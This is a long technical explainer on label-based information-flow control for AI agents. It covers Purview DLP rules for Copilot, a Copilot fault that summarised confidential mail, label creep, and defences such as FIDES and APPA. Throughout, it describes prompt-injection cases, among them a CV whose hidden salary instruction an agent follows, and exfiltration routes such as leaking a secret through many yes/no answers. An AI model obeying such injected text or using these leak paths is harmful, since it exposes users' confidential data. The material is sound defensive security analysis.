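Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check both the label's usage rights and the DLP rule before promising that Copilot cannot read a document library, because the label's name does not indicate either one.

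A label can also include a setting that stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a file's contents to Microsoft's online services for analysis. Collab365's *Sensitivity label setting expands Copilot content blocking* describes an expansion of this setting scheduled by Microsoft for June 2026. The setting works file by file, so it doesn't protect older documents that nobody has labelled.

The DLP rule is less precise than a reader-set check. If Alex wants a summary of the sales forecast for himself, a reader-set check would allow it, because he may read the forecast. The DLP rule blocks it because of the label, regardless of who asks or where the summary would go. If the rule doesn't list the forecast's label, Copilot can use the figures in a draft, and the rule doesn't check whether Alex then sends that draft to Marco. The company needs a separate rule to check outgoing mail.

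### Which items the rule reaches

Even a correctly labeled item can fall outside this rule's scope. According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 and excludes calendar invitations. If Priya sent a confidential email in December 2024, Copilot may use it even if the label is correct and the rule lists that label.

Files stored outside Microsoft's cloud used to be another exception. Copilot looked up a file's label through its cloud address, so the rule missed documents on a laptop's disk. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that the rule would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they were stored. By 17 July 2026, Microsoft's roadmap listed the change as launched. Coverage rose because Copilot could now find these files' existing labels, and nobody had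 to change policies or relabel files.

A policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a test done before then may show the old behaviour. Administrators can run a policy in simulation mode, which corresponds to the dry run in Agent Framework.

### Scanning what the user types

Purview can also scan the text of a request to Copilot for "sensitive information types," such as card, passport or social security numbers, and a company can define its own. Microsoft's documentation from April 2026 describes two rules for requests that contain such information, both then in preview. One stops Copilot from answering. The other lets it answer from the company's own data but prevents it from using the request in a web search.

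The web-search rule is a check at a sink. Suppose Alex types a customer's passport number and asks which documents the customer still has to supply. Copilot can look through the customer's file but cannot search the web, whereas under the stricter rule Alex would get no answer.

These scans cover only the text that Alex types. If he uploads a spreadsheet containing the same passport number, Purview does not scan it, so the number triggers neither rule. Administrators also cannot combine a scan and a label in one rule, such as a rule that applies only when a document is labelled "Confidential" and contains a card number. They can put the two conditions in separate rules within the same policy, but each rule acts independently.

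### Labels on documents that Copilot creates

When Copilot writes a document from labelled sources, the new document can inherit a label from them. Microsoft says the document also inherits the label's protection settings, so a draft based on an encrypted contract is encrypted too. If several sources have labels, Copilot applies the one with the highest priority. Copilot's chat answers also show the highest-priority label among the data used, but this only informs the user and does not label text that the user pastes elsewhere.

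Label inheritance in Word dates from early 2024, and Microsoft later documented it for PowerPoint and Outlook. Files that Copilot itself generates, such as a finished report Alex requests in a chat, reportedly did not inherit labels automatically until 1 July 2026. According to Microsoft's release notes for that date, as described in Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026), these files now take the highest label in the referenced data. If Copilot can't apply a label, it notifies the user, who should settle the classification before sharing the file. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) gives the same account of the notes.

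Kusenberg tested this with documents labelled "Highly Confidential" about an invented company takeover. He asked Copilot to turn the conversation into a Word report and did not mention a label. The report opened in Word as "Highly Confidential." Kusenberg takes the label shown in Word as proof, but not Copilot's reply that the report kept its classification, because a language model generated that reply. This is a single demonstration, and he did not trace how Copilot chose the label.

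"Referenced data" may cover less than a context label does. If a confidential email influences a report but Copilot does not count it as referenced, the report's label could be too permissive.

For a simple ladder of levels, taking the highest label gives the same result as a join. It can go wrong when labels have different audiences. Suppose a "Personnel" label has priority 4 and lets Alex and Nadia open a file, while a "Sales" label has priority 3 and lets Alex and Priya open one. Alex asks Copilot to combine a file of each kind. The new report gets the "Personnel" label, so Nadia can open it and read sales figures that she could not see before. A join of the reader sets would have excluded her:

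{Alex, Nadia} ∩ {Alex, Priya} = {Alex}.

Let *R*ᵢ be the set of people that label *i* allows to open a file. The highest label is safe for every combination only if

*R*ᵢ ⊆ *R*ⱼ whenever label *i* has a higher priority than label *j*.

A label with a higher number must not give access to anyone whom a lower-numbered label excludes. Microsoft says only that a higher number "usually" means more restrictive permissions, so a company whose departments have their own encrypted labels would have to check that its labels meet this condition.

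Microsoft notes that services can encrypt a message without labelling it. Copilot still checks the user's rights to such a message, but a new document based on it does not inherit the encryption, because there is no label to pass on. Copilot also does not recognise labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. According to Microsoft, data from a confidential chat appears without its label, and a new document cannot inherit the label.

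Inheritance labels the report after Copilot has read the takeover documents, whereas a DLP rule for "Highly Confidential" would have kept their contents out of the report. If such a rule works perfectly, Copilot never uses a file with that label, so no generated report inherits the label from a file. Inheritance therefore matters most for labels that a company doesn't block, such as "Confidential" when its rule covers only "Highly Confidential."

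The two can also interact later. If the company adds a rule for "Highly Confidential" next month, Copilot will no longer be able to use the report it wrote, even to shorten it for Alex.

### Keeping outside mail out of Copilot's answers

Because Purview labels don't record trust, Microsoft handles mail from outsiders with a source binding. A DLP policy can stop Copilot from using emails sent by external senders. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) says that Copilot will then not refer to these emails, summarise them or base answers on them. They still arrive in Alex's mailbox, and he can read them himself.

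The control has been in public preview since June 2026 and is off by default. Microsoft originally planned the general release for July 2026, but by November it had postponed the release to June 2027. Its roadmap entry for the control also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* explains that the rule matches senders outside the organisation's accepted domains, which are the domains the organisation receives mail for. A supplier of 20 years therefore counts as external, the same as an unknown sender.

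Like GitHub's integrity filter, the rule keeps outsiders' text away from the model altogether, so Alex cannot ask Copilot what a customer wants or have it summarise a long exchange with a law firm. The integrity rule from Costa and colleagues would allow such a summary. For a sales team, whose mail comes largely from customers, Microsoft's rule would remove much of the reason to use Copilot for email.

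Like any sender rule, the mail rule misses a stranger's text when a colleague such as Priya forwards it. Outsiders' text can also reach Copilot through files. A job applicant's CV might contain an instruction, and once somebody saves the CV in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the mail rule does not apply to it and it counts as what Microsoft's notice calls "trusted internal" data.

### Sensitive files that have no label

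A DLP rule based on labels cannot match an unlabeled file. If a personnel manager saves a salary review without a label, and Alex has permission to open it, Copilot can use it to answer him. Copilot's default for unlabeled files is therefore permissive, within the limits of the user's own permissions.

Bertram explains that a Copilot policy cannot reverse this with a catch-all rule that blocks everything without an approved label. The scanning rules examine typed requests, not stored files, so the salary review could contain a hundred bank account numbers and still pass.

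A company therefore has to label its files first. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* recommends setting up default labels and policies before employees use Copilot widely. A default label helps only if a rule or a protection setting acts on it. If new files become "Internal" by default and the rule lists only "Highly Confidential," Copilot can still use the salary review despite its label. If the administrator adds "Internal" to the rule, Copilot loses access to the salary review and to most other new documents.

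Automatic labelling is more selective. A scan might find the account numbers and label the review "Highly Confidential," and the existing rule would then apply. Any review the scanner misses stays unlabelled.

Microsoft plans a control that would keep files and emails out of Cowork's answers if a scan has already classified them as sensitive, even if they have no label. Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that carries out tasks and creates files. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported the plan on 3 December 2026 and gave January 2027 as the estimated date for both the preview and the general release, so customers could not yet use the control in early December. The date may change, since Microsoft delayed the release of its external-mail control by 11 months.

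The new control would extend a broader set of protections for Cowork. Microsoft's roadmap entry of 8 September 2026 described a single DLP policy for Copilot and Cowork that covers labelled sources, sensitive requests and web searches. The policy still did not cover unlabelled files. Microsoft planned the preview for September and the general release for October.

The planned control resembles an add-only scanner on top of a permissive default. It could keep the salary review out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified it as sensitive. If Purview had never scanned the file, or had scanned it and found nothing, the file would have no label or classification, and Cowork could presumably still use it. The plan concerns Cowork, so it may not close the same gap in Copilot Chat.

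### Fault CW1226324

On 21 January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault, tracked as CW1226324, that caused the "work tab" in Copilot Chat to summarise emails labelled confidential, although the affected companies had DLP policies to prevent this. Microsoft's advisory, quoted by Windows Central, confirms that the messages had "a sensitivity label applied and a DLP policy is configured."

The cause was an error in the code that selects emails for Copilot. The error let Copilot pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they were labeled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says the inbox was not affected. It adds that a message in Sent Items can contain earlier emails from the same conversation, so text that other people had sent to the user may also have reached Copilot.

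Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the company issued a configuration update worldwide and said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) criticises Microsoft for being slow to acknowledge the fault but says the company then fixed it promptly.

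Copilot uses the permissions of the person asking, which is consistent with Microsoft's statement. If Alex asked about the sales forecast, Copilot might summarise a confidential draft in his own mailbox, which he could already open. Copilot would not show him a draft from Priya's mailbox unless he had access to it.

But the companies had written their policies to stop Copilot from processing these messages even for people allowed to read them, and that protection failed. A summary is also easier to pass on by mistake than the original email. If Alex pasted the summary into a message to Marco, the email's label would not automatically come with it.

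Every message in the advisory was correctly labelled confidential, so the label had 100 percent coverage for those messages. The rule correctly listed that label, but enforcement failed, and Copilot picked up messages that the rule should have excluded. An audit that compared each email with its label would have found nothing wrong, and better scanning or more careful labelling would not have prevented the fault.

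A company can use encryption as a separate control alongside a DLP rule, so that protection does not depend on one check. Encryption probably would not have helped much here, because the person who writes and encrypts an email normally keeps full rights to it, including EXTRACT.

An administrator can detect this kind of failure only by testing Copilot itself. Bertram suggests asking Copilot the same question before and after the rule takes effect and comparing the answers. To catch CW1226324, the test would have needed a labelled message in Sent Items or Drafts that contained a distinctive phrase. A test that used only inbox messages would have passed while the fault was active.

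## How labels spread and restrict more than they should

The Copilot fault let correctly labelled messages through. Correct labels can also lead to the opposite error, blocking something harmless, even when every check works as designed. A language model may use any part of its context, so the program gives each output the join of the labels on everything the model has read. In the basic design from Costa and colleagues, the join even includes the labels of the tool descriptions. They call this rule sound but say it may be overly conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end result "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

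### One private file in a run of five reads

Suppose Alex's agent reads five items and, after each one, tries to send Marco a short message based only on that item. Alex's team is Alex, Priya, Marco and Nadia. The whole team may read four of the items, but only Alex and Nadia may read the fifth, Alex's salary review.

| Item read | Its label | Context label afterwards | Message to Marco |
|---|---|---|---|
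| Team calendar | Whole team | Whole team | Sent |
| Project plan | Whole team | Whole team | Sent |
| Salary review | {Alex, Nadia} | {Alex, Nadia} | Blocked, correctly |
| Canteen menu | Whole team | {Alex, Nadia} | Blocked needlessly |
| Room bookings | Whole team | {Alex, Nadia} | Blocked needlessly |

The labels on the five items have 100 percent coverage and 100 percent precision. But the program blocks three messages and only one of them needed blocking, so the precision of its decisions is 33 percent.

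Precision depends on the order of the reads as well as on the labels. If the agent had opened the salary review last, the program would have correctly blocked one message. If it had opened the review first, the program would have blocked all five, for a precision of 20 percent. In a run of *n* reads with one private file in position *k*, the program blocks *n* − *k* + 1 such messages, and the precision is 1/(*n* − *k* + 1).

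A context label cannot become less restrictive on its own, because a join never relaxes a label. Kravchenko and colleagues show that with a finite set of labels, the tightening stops after finitely many steps. In Alex's team, the reader set can lose at most three names if Alex may read everything, and the trust level can drop only once. The label can therefore change at most four times, however long the run is.

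Small labelling error rates also matter more in long runs. If a scanner wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless items, as in the invented example with 1,000 items, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 harmless items is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56 percent. More than half of runs with 20 harmless items would therefore pick up an unjustified restriction, which would apply to everything the agent wrote afterwards.

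### Labels per run, per message and per field

A program can keep one label for the whole run, a label for each message in the conversation, or a label for each field or variable. These choices lead to different labels for the message about the canteen menu:

| Program keeps a label for | Label on the message about the menu | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| The run | {Alex, Nadia}, because of the salary review | Updating one label after each read |
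| Each message | Whole team, if the model call leaves out the salary review | Choosing which messages each model call includes |
| Each field or variable | Whole team, if the step uses only the menu | Storing values separately and recording which step uses which |

Finer labels help only if the program keeps some data out of the model's context, but the usual agent loop sends the model the entire conversation on every call. Field labels can separate data within one record, such as a desk number everyone may see and a home address only Nadia may see.

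*SPA* tracks labels at this finer level. It has a plan of the agent's steps, in which each result is a named variable with its own label, and a program checks the plan step by step. For a step *s* that uses the variables *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the label is

λ_eff(*s*) = *pc* ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*ₙ).

A step that sends Marco the menu takes the menu's label and *pc*. The salary review does not affect it, even if an earlier step in the same plan read the review.

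*pc*, short for program counter, is the label of the circumstances in which the step runs. It matters when a decision depends on restricted data. Suppose a plan sends Marco the menu only if the review recommends a pay rise. The menu itself is harmless, but Marco could infer the recommendation from its arrival. If *pc* includes the review's label, the program blocks the message.

A tool call's result gets the join of λ_eff(*s*) and a label declared for the tool's output. If the tool is a language model that summarises the menu and the salary review together, its summary gets both labels. Variables therefore keep data separate between model calls, but not within a single call.

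Finer labels also make partial answers possible. When *SPA* displays results to a user, it checks each item separately and removes only those that fail. If the whole display had one label, a single restricted item would block all of it.

Text without fields is harder to divide into separately labelled parts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that token boundaries do not show which stretches of text should share a label. For an agent that browses the web, the paper suggests labelling text by the site it came from. This gives a company's own documentation a different label from an unknown blog, but it gives an article and the readers' comments below it the same label.

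### Label creep in a network of agents

Dividing a task among several agents can also limit label creep, because each agent has its own context. Gregory and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, simulated how much this helps. They did not run a language model. Their program moved labels through networks of abstract agents under four assumptions:

- Certain tool calls introduce a high-sensitivity label, and all others introduce a low one.
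- Labels travel with context, both to later tool calls that depend on it and through any agent that relays it.
- An agent that receives high-sensitivity context keeps the high label for the rest of the task.
- Nothing lowers a label.

Most of the experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls depended on the results of others. In the comparison of network shapes, the program divided the calls at random among five agents. Gregory and colleagues measured loss as

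loss = (tool calls in a high-sensitivity state) / (all tool calls).

A call counts toward the loss if it introduces the high label or runs while its agent already carries one. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the loss is at least 20 percent. To separate the effect of the network from that of the task, the researchers subtracted the loss in an ideal network. An ideal network has a direct link between every two agents that must exchange results for that task and no other links.

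With four sensitive calls, this excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which all messages pass through a central agent. In a 20-call task, that is one additional call. The excess was about 4 points for a hierarchy of managers and 3 points for a ring. A full mesh, which links every agent to every other, did as well as the ideal network. The excess also grew with the number of calls in a task.

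The difference comes from relaying. Suppose one agent reads payroll data and sends it to a second agent that needs it. In a star, the data passes through the central agent, which then carries the high label and passes it on when it later relays a meeting time to a third agent. In a mesh, the data goes directly to the second agent, so the third agent doesn't receive the label.

Loss was lowest in networks with many direct links. Across nine networks, the Spearman correlation between loss and density, the share of possible links that exist, was as strong as −0.96. A value of −1 would mean that ranking the networks by density gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by loss. Loss also tended to rise with the average number of steps between agents, with a correlation of up to 0.87. These results come from only nine simulated networks that all follow the same invented rules, so they are weaker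 evidence about real agents than about the simulation.

Adding agents also reduced loss, but somebody has to monitor each link between them. A mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise and give the example of one that needs 70 percent fewer links than a mesh on average. The network they drew with that setting had a density of 0.7, so it had only 30 percent fewer links.

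An easier measure is to give the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all banking data. This lowered loss in every network tested but widened the gap between the ideal network and the poorly connected ones.

None of these figures measures how often calls are wrongly blocked. A call in a high-sensitivity state may still be allowed, and the measure does not distinguish a call that used payroll data from one that merely came later. Even the ideal network had substantial loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system's structure alone cannot prevent label creep and that some form of declassification is necessary.

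### Keeping only the labels that influenced the output

The message about the canteen menu did not need the salary review. If a program could establish that, it could leave the review's label off the message. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed a method for this, called permissive propagation. It works in five steps:

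1. Run the model on all the documents and record its answer.
2. Join the documents' labels, and list the more permissive labels that some of the documents would produce.
3. For each of those labels, leave out the documents it does not cover and measure how much less likely the recorded answer becomes.
4. Choose a label for which the change is small, and run the model again on only the documents that label covers.
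5. Return the new answer with the new label, and discard the old answer.

The third step uses perplexity, which is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to each token of the answer. If *C* is the full set of documents and *C*′ the reduced set, the program accepts the reduced set when

perplexity(answer | *C*′) − perplexity(answer | *C*) ≤ λ,

where λ is now a tolerance that the developer sets, not a label. Suppose that the model gives the tokens of "Thursday is fish" an average probability of 0.80 with the salary review in its context and 0.78 without it. Perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.28, well within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their tests with agents. If Marco had asked how large Alex's pay rise was, the average probability might fall to 0.10 without the review. Perplexity would then be 10, and the program would keep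 the restrictive label.

The estimate of influence can be wrong, and an attacker can try to distort it. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that this does not make the label unsafe, because the model produces the final answer without seeing the documents whose labels the program dropped. If the program wrongly treats the salary review as irrelevant, Marco gets a poor answer about the pay rise, but the answer does not reveal the figure.

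This argument covers the text of the answer but not the choice of label. The program chooses the label by comparing the reduced documents with an answer based on all of them, including the salary review, so Marco could learn something from whether a reply arrives. The proof by Costa and colleagues leaves out a similar leak through an agent's decisions. The argument also fails if a developer skips the second run to save time and attaches the permissive label to the original answer, because the label is then only as reliable as the estimate.

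Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. One test used questions about pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles. A better label was possible for 647 of its 3,465 questions, because the trusted article was enough to answer them. Another test used 40 handwritten conversations with an agent, and a better label was possible in 20 of them.

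| Test | Model size | Possible improvements found | Permissive labels that left out a needed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7 billion | 57% | 23% |
| News articles | 70 billion | 39% | 19% |
| Agent conversations | 7 billion | 17 of 20 | 1 of 18 |
| Agent conversations | 70 billion | 19 of 20 | 2 of 21 |

The news figures come from a version of the test where the search step always found the relevant articles. With a realistic search step, the smaller model found 50 percent of the possible improvements, and 30 percent of its permissive labels left out a needed source. The paper's headline claim of improvement in more than 85 percent of cases comes from the agent conversations, so it depends on 20 examples that the researchers wrote themselves.

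Asking the model which documents it used was less reliable than the method based on perplexity. In the agent conversations, asking found 45 percent of the possible improvements with the smaller model and 80 percent with the larger one. In a harder test with 14 documents per question, each with its own label, the larger model named the right combinations of documents for 13 percent of the questions, while the perplexity method found them for 86 percent.

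Better labels require extra model calls. With two levels, such as trusted and untrusted, the program needs only a few, but if all 14 documents have incomparable labels, there are 2¹⁴ (16,384) combinations. The program can skip most of them by abandoning a branch of the search when the answer becomes too unlikely, but the worst case still grows exponentially. Results also depended strongly on the tolerance, and the best value differed between tests, so a company would have to tune it on its own data.

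Siddiqui and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit the method's caution by adding distracting untrusted text so that the program cannot improve the label. The agent would remain safe but become less useful.

The search is unnecessary when the recipient is known in advance. If Alex asks for a reply to Marco, the program can limit the model to documents Marco may read. Permissive propagation is more useful when the agent gathers material before anyone decides where the result will go.

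### Measuring influence in bits

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with a measure of how much information an output carries about each input. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *GIF*. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, considers small random changes to the numbers for one passage and estimates how much the model's next-token probabilities move in response. It aims to measure the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*) between the random change *U* and the next token *Y*, which is how much one reveals about the other.

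In one example, an agent screening job applications reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the hidden instruction, 27 from the company's hiring criteria and 16 from the remaining text. Because every part has some influence, dropping labels only from parts with zero influence would restrict the recommendation as much as the ordinary join does. A developer therefore has to set a threshold above zero.

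Calculating the mutual information exactly is impractical for a large model, so the method computes an upper bound on it. Štorek and colleagues prove, with a machine-checked proof, that

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF(τ) + *o*(τ) as τ → 0,

where τ is the scale of the random changes and *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The guarantee is therefore local. It concerns tiny changes around one particular prompt and does not limit what would happen if a different salary or a different email stood in the same place. A conventional guarantee of secrecy has to cover exactly that case. The proof also assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes, and it does not verify any deployed model.

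In tests on three agent benchmarks, Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect coverage of harmful flows. They got their best balance of precision and coverage by having a small language model decide whether each flagged flow was acceptable. This method matched or exceeded a much more expensive model that judged the agent's behaviour directly. However, the final decision again depends on a language model's judgement. If a program used that judgement to drop labels from an answer already written, a mistake could disclose restricted data. With the second run that Siddiqui and colleagues require, the same mistake would only make the answer worse.

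### TaintBench and the detection of influence

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well programs can detect whether untrusted text influenced an agent's action. Its tool, NeuroTaint, examines the log of a finished run. It searches the arguments of each consequential tool call for text copied or paraphrased from outside sources. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call without the outside text. It also stores records of where data came from, so it can connect an email the agent saved on Monday with a report it wrote on Thursday.

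They also built the test, TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios across 20 software frameworks for agents. In 200 of them, outside text influences the action, and in the other 200 it does not. The comparison was with FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Influence detected | 187 | 108 |
| Influence missed | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms | 16 | 106 |
| Correctly cleared | 184 | 94 |
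| Precision | 187/203 (92%) | 108/214 (50%) |
| Coverage | 187/200 (93.5%) | 108/200 (54%) |

Coverage here means the share of influenced actions that the tool detects, not the share of sensitive data that the labels restrict. FIDES flagged 54 percent of the scenarios with influence and 53 percent of those without, so its flags were almost no help in telling the two apart.

FIDES prevents actions that untrusted data could have influenced and does not try to detect whether it did. If an agent has read a stranger's web page, blocking a consequential call is correct under FIDES's rules even if the page turned out not to matter. Of the 106 false alarms, 94 occurred in scenarios of this kind, where the agent read from a source and used a sink but the source did not affect the sink. These false alarms give a rough idea of how often a cautious rule restricts actions that nothing untrusted influenced.

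The misses are harder to interpret. Within a single run, a context label should not miss any influence, because everything the model writes after reading untrusted text counts as untrusted. Yet FIDES missed 23 of the 40 cases in which outside text changed the agent's choice of action without appearing in that action. In four of the 20 frameworks, it flagged nothing. Cai and colleagues describe their version of FIDES as checking for known paths between labelled tools, so these misses may be due more to that version than to the join. FIDES also missed 25 of the 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents, many of them because a label disappears at that point unless the program stores it with the data.

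Cai and colleagues fixed the scenarios' labels before comparing the two tools, and two of them reviewed every scenario template, but they designed the test around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. On two older benchmarks from other researchers, which record whether an action was unsafe, the tools performed almost identically. The main test also used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's measured coverage fell to 55 percent, partly because the stronger model ignored some attacks. Those scenarios still count as positive, so the test records a miss even when no influence occurred.

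Half of the TaintBench scenarios involve influence, which inflates the precision figures. If only 1 percent of an agent's actions were influenced, NeuroTaint's precision would be about 11 percent at the same error rates.

NeuroTaint examines a run only after the message has gone out, so it cannot replace a check at the sink. But a developer could apply it to the log from a dry run to estimate how many of the blocked actions actually drew on restricted or untrusted data. The estimate would probably be too high in an ordinary office. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the agent's output shares a topic with an outside source but does not derive from it, and NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14. If Alex's agent reads a customer's email about an invoice and then writes to Priya about the same invoice from the company's own records, NeuroTaint may well attribute the message to the customer's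 email.

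## Ways to release or isolate data so that work can continue

Once Alex's salary review is in the context, reading more data cannot relax the context label enough to allow a message to Marco. The program can either keep the review out of the main model's context or authorise a release afterwards. FIDES and APPA isolate data in this way, and a design called Prudentia helps the agent plan so that it needs fewer releases.

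### Hiding restricted results in variables

FIDES hides a result only if showing it would change the context label. It works in three steps:

1. When a tool returns a result, the program compares the label of each field with the context label.
2. If a field's label would tighten the context label, the program stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the other fields as usual.
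3. The model can use the name as an argument in a later tool call. The program then substitutes the stored contents, which keep their own label.

An agent's decision to call a tool can therefore stay trusted even when the text it passes to the tool is untrusted. For example, a policy for sending email might require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body.

Suppose Alex asks the agent to forward his three latest emails to Priya. The agent can fetch the emails into a variable and pass the variable to the mail tool without reading them. An instruction hidden in one of the emails then reaches Priya but not the main model. The program still checks whether Priya may read the emails.

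If Alex wants a summary instead, the agent gives the variable to a quarantined model. The program stores the summary in a new variable, labeled with the join of the labels involved. The hidden instruction could make the summary empty or misleading, but it could not make the main model send the summary to someone else.

In some tasks, which Costa and colleagues call data-dependent, the main model's next step depends on what the emails contain. For example, Alex might say, "Add a calendar entry if anyone proposes a meeting." The main model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no query about the emails and open only the answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading the contents.

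### Why a yes-or-no answer carries less risk than free text

The quarantined model can return its answer in a fixed format. A technique called constrained decoding enforces the format by letting the model generate only tokens that fit it. FIDES adds the format to the label, so that a label becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual label and μ is the type of the data. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

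yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A choice from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from eight options at most three. A yes-or-no answer is therefore too short to contain a stranger's instruction to send a file to a particular address. The answer is still untrusted, but a company can write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text.

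Restricting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer does not make the answer true. An email can contain an instruction that leads the model to answer yes when nobody has proposed a meeting. A false yes would be a nuisance if it only added a calendar entry, but that single bit could do serious damage if it triggered a payment.

Several short answers can also reveal a long secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ values (about a million), enough to identify any six-digit number. Joining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, so the label does not show how many questions the agent has asked. A policy that releases confidential data in small pieces therefore needs a separate limit on the number of questions.

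### The AgentDojo results and newer runs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The integrity labels therefore covered every attack by design, so the results show how well the planner and policies work with suitable labels, but not how well a company could assign them.

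With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, whose model could still open a variable and follow the instructions in it. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provided the security against these attacks, and the purpose of hiding data was to let the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise block.

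The count of zero comes from a manual review of the attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful. Costa and colleagues excluded calls that a policy stopped, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, such as by planting a travel recommendation. FIDES does not try to prevent this last kind of attack.

These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four environments:

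| Model | Basic agent, no checks | FIDES, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 61% | 42% | 50% |
| o1 | 84% | 78% | 44% | 61% |

With the policy checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, before rounding. With the checks off for both, it completed 6.3 points fewer with o1 and 23.7 points fewer with GPT-4o, which often confused variables or failed to use the quarantined model. The 6.3-point gap does not include tasks lost because of the policies. FIDES with o1 and the checks on completed about 23 points fewer tasks than the basic agent with no checks.

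The policy was meant to stop some of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works. In other cases, the model caused the failure. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the list made the context untrusted.

The tested version did not use constrained decoding and hid data based only on integrity labels. The results therefore provide no evidence about how well fixed answer formats work, or about how many tasks an agent could complete if the program also hid confidential data.

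*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models. Without human help, FIDES completed 50 percent of the tasks with o3-mini, 53 percent with o4-mini and 57 percent with GPT-5. A basic agent with the same checks completed 35.5, 42.5 and 43 percent. Hiding data added 11 to 15 percentage points, about the same as in 2025.

The attacks in AgentDojo have become less informative. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed none of the injections in 160 undefended office episodes, compared with 31 percent for GPT-4o. Even a defence that did nothing would score zero successful attacks in such a test, so they used other benchmarks for APPA.

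### Reading in a disposable branch

A quarantined model can only answer questions about data that the agent has already fetched. APPA lets the agent start a temporary copy of itself, called a child, which can use tools and work through several steps. A typical run has four steps:

1. The agent chooses a format for the result before the child reads anything.
2. The program starts the child with the conversation so far and the parent's current label.
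3. The child reads files or web pages, and their labels tighten only the child's context label.
4. The program checks that the result fits the format, passes it to the parent and discards the child's conversation.

Suppose a support agent has to read a public issue tracker and then update an internal database. If it read the tracker itself, its context would become untrusted and it could no longer write to the database. A child agent can read the tracker instead and return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name. The child's output can include yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits and choices from a list, but no free text.

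The program joins the result's label into the parent's context label, as it would for any other data. The result does not become trusted or public just because it fits the format; whoever sets up the system has to decide that values from this check may carry a more permissive label. Kravchenko and colleagues treat this as an explicit decision to trust the value, because a child that has read an injection can still choose a false ticket number or the wrong severity.

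The child also has to start with the parent's label. Otherwise, an agent that had read Alex's salary review could start a child with a clean label, and the child could send the contents to Marco. Approvals the parent obtained do not carry over to the child.

Discarding a child does not undo actions it has completed, such as sending an email. APPA therefore keeps one log of completed actions for the parent and all its children, so an announcement sent by a discarded child still counts under a rule that allows only one.

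*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a programming language's types to restrict sub-agents. The agent writes a short Haskell program, and a type checker rejects it before it runs if it does not have the declared type. A Haskell program's type shows whether it can read files or use the network, so if a developer declares that a sub-agent returns a plain integer, the sub-agent can do neither. A parent agent can give its sub-agents stricter limits than its own but not looser ones. The method relies on the compiler and on the developer's choice of type. A type that prevents all outside effects may still let a message through, since a 64-bit integer can encode eight characters of text.

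### What APPA achieved in tests

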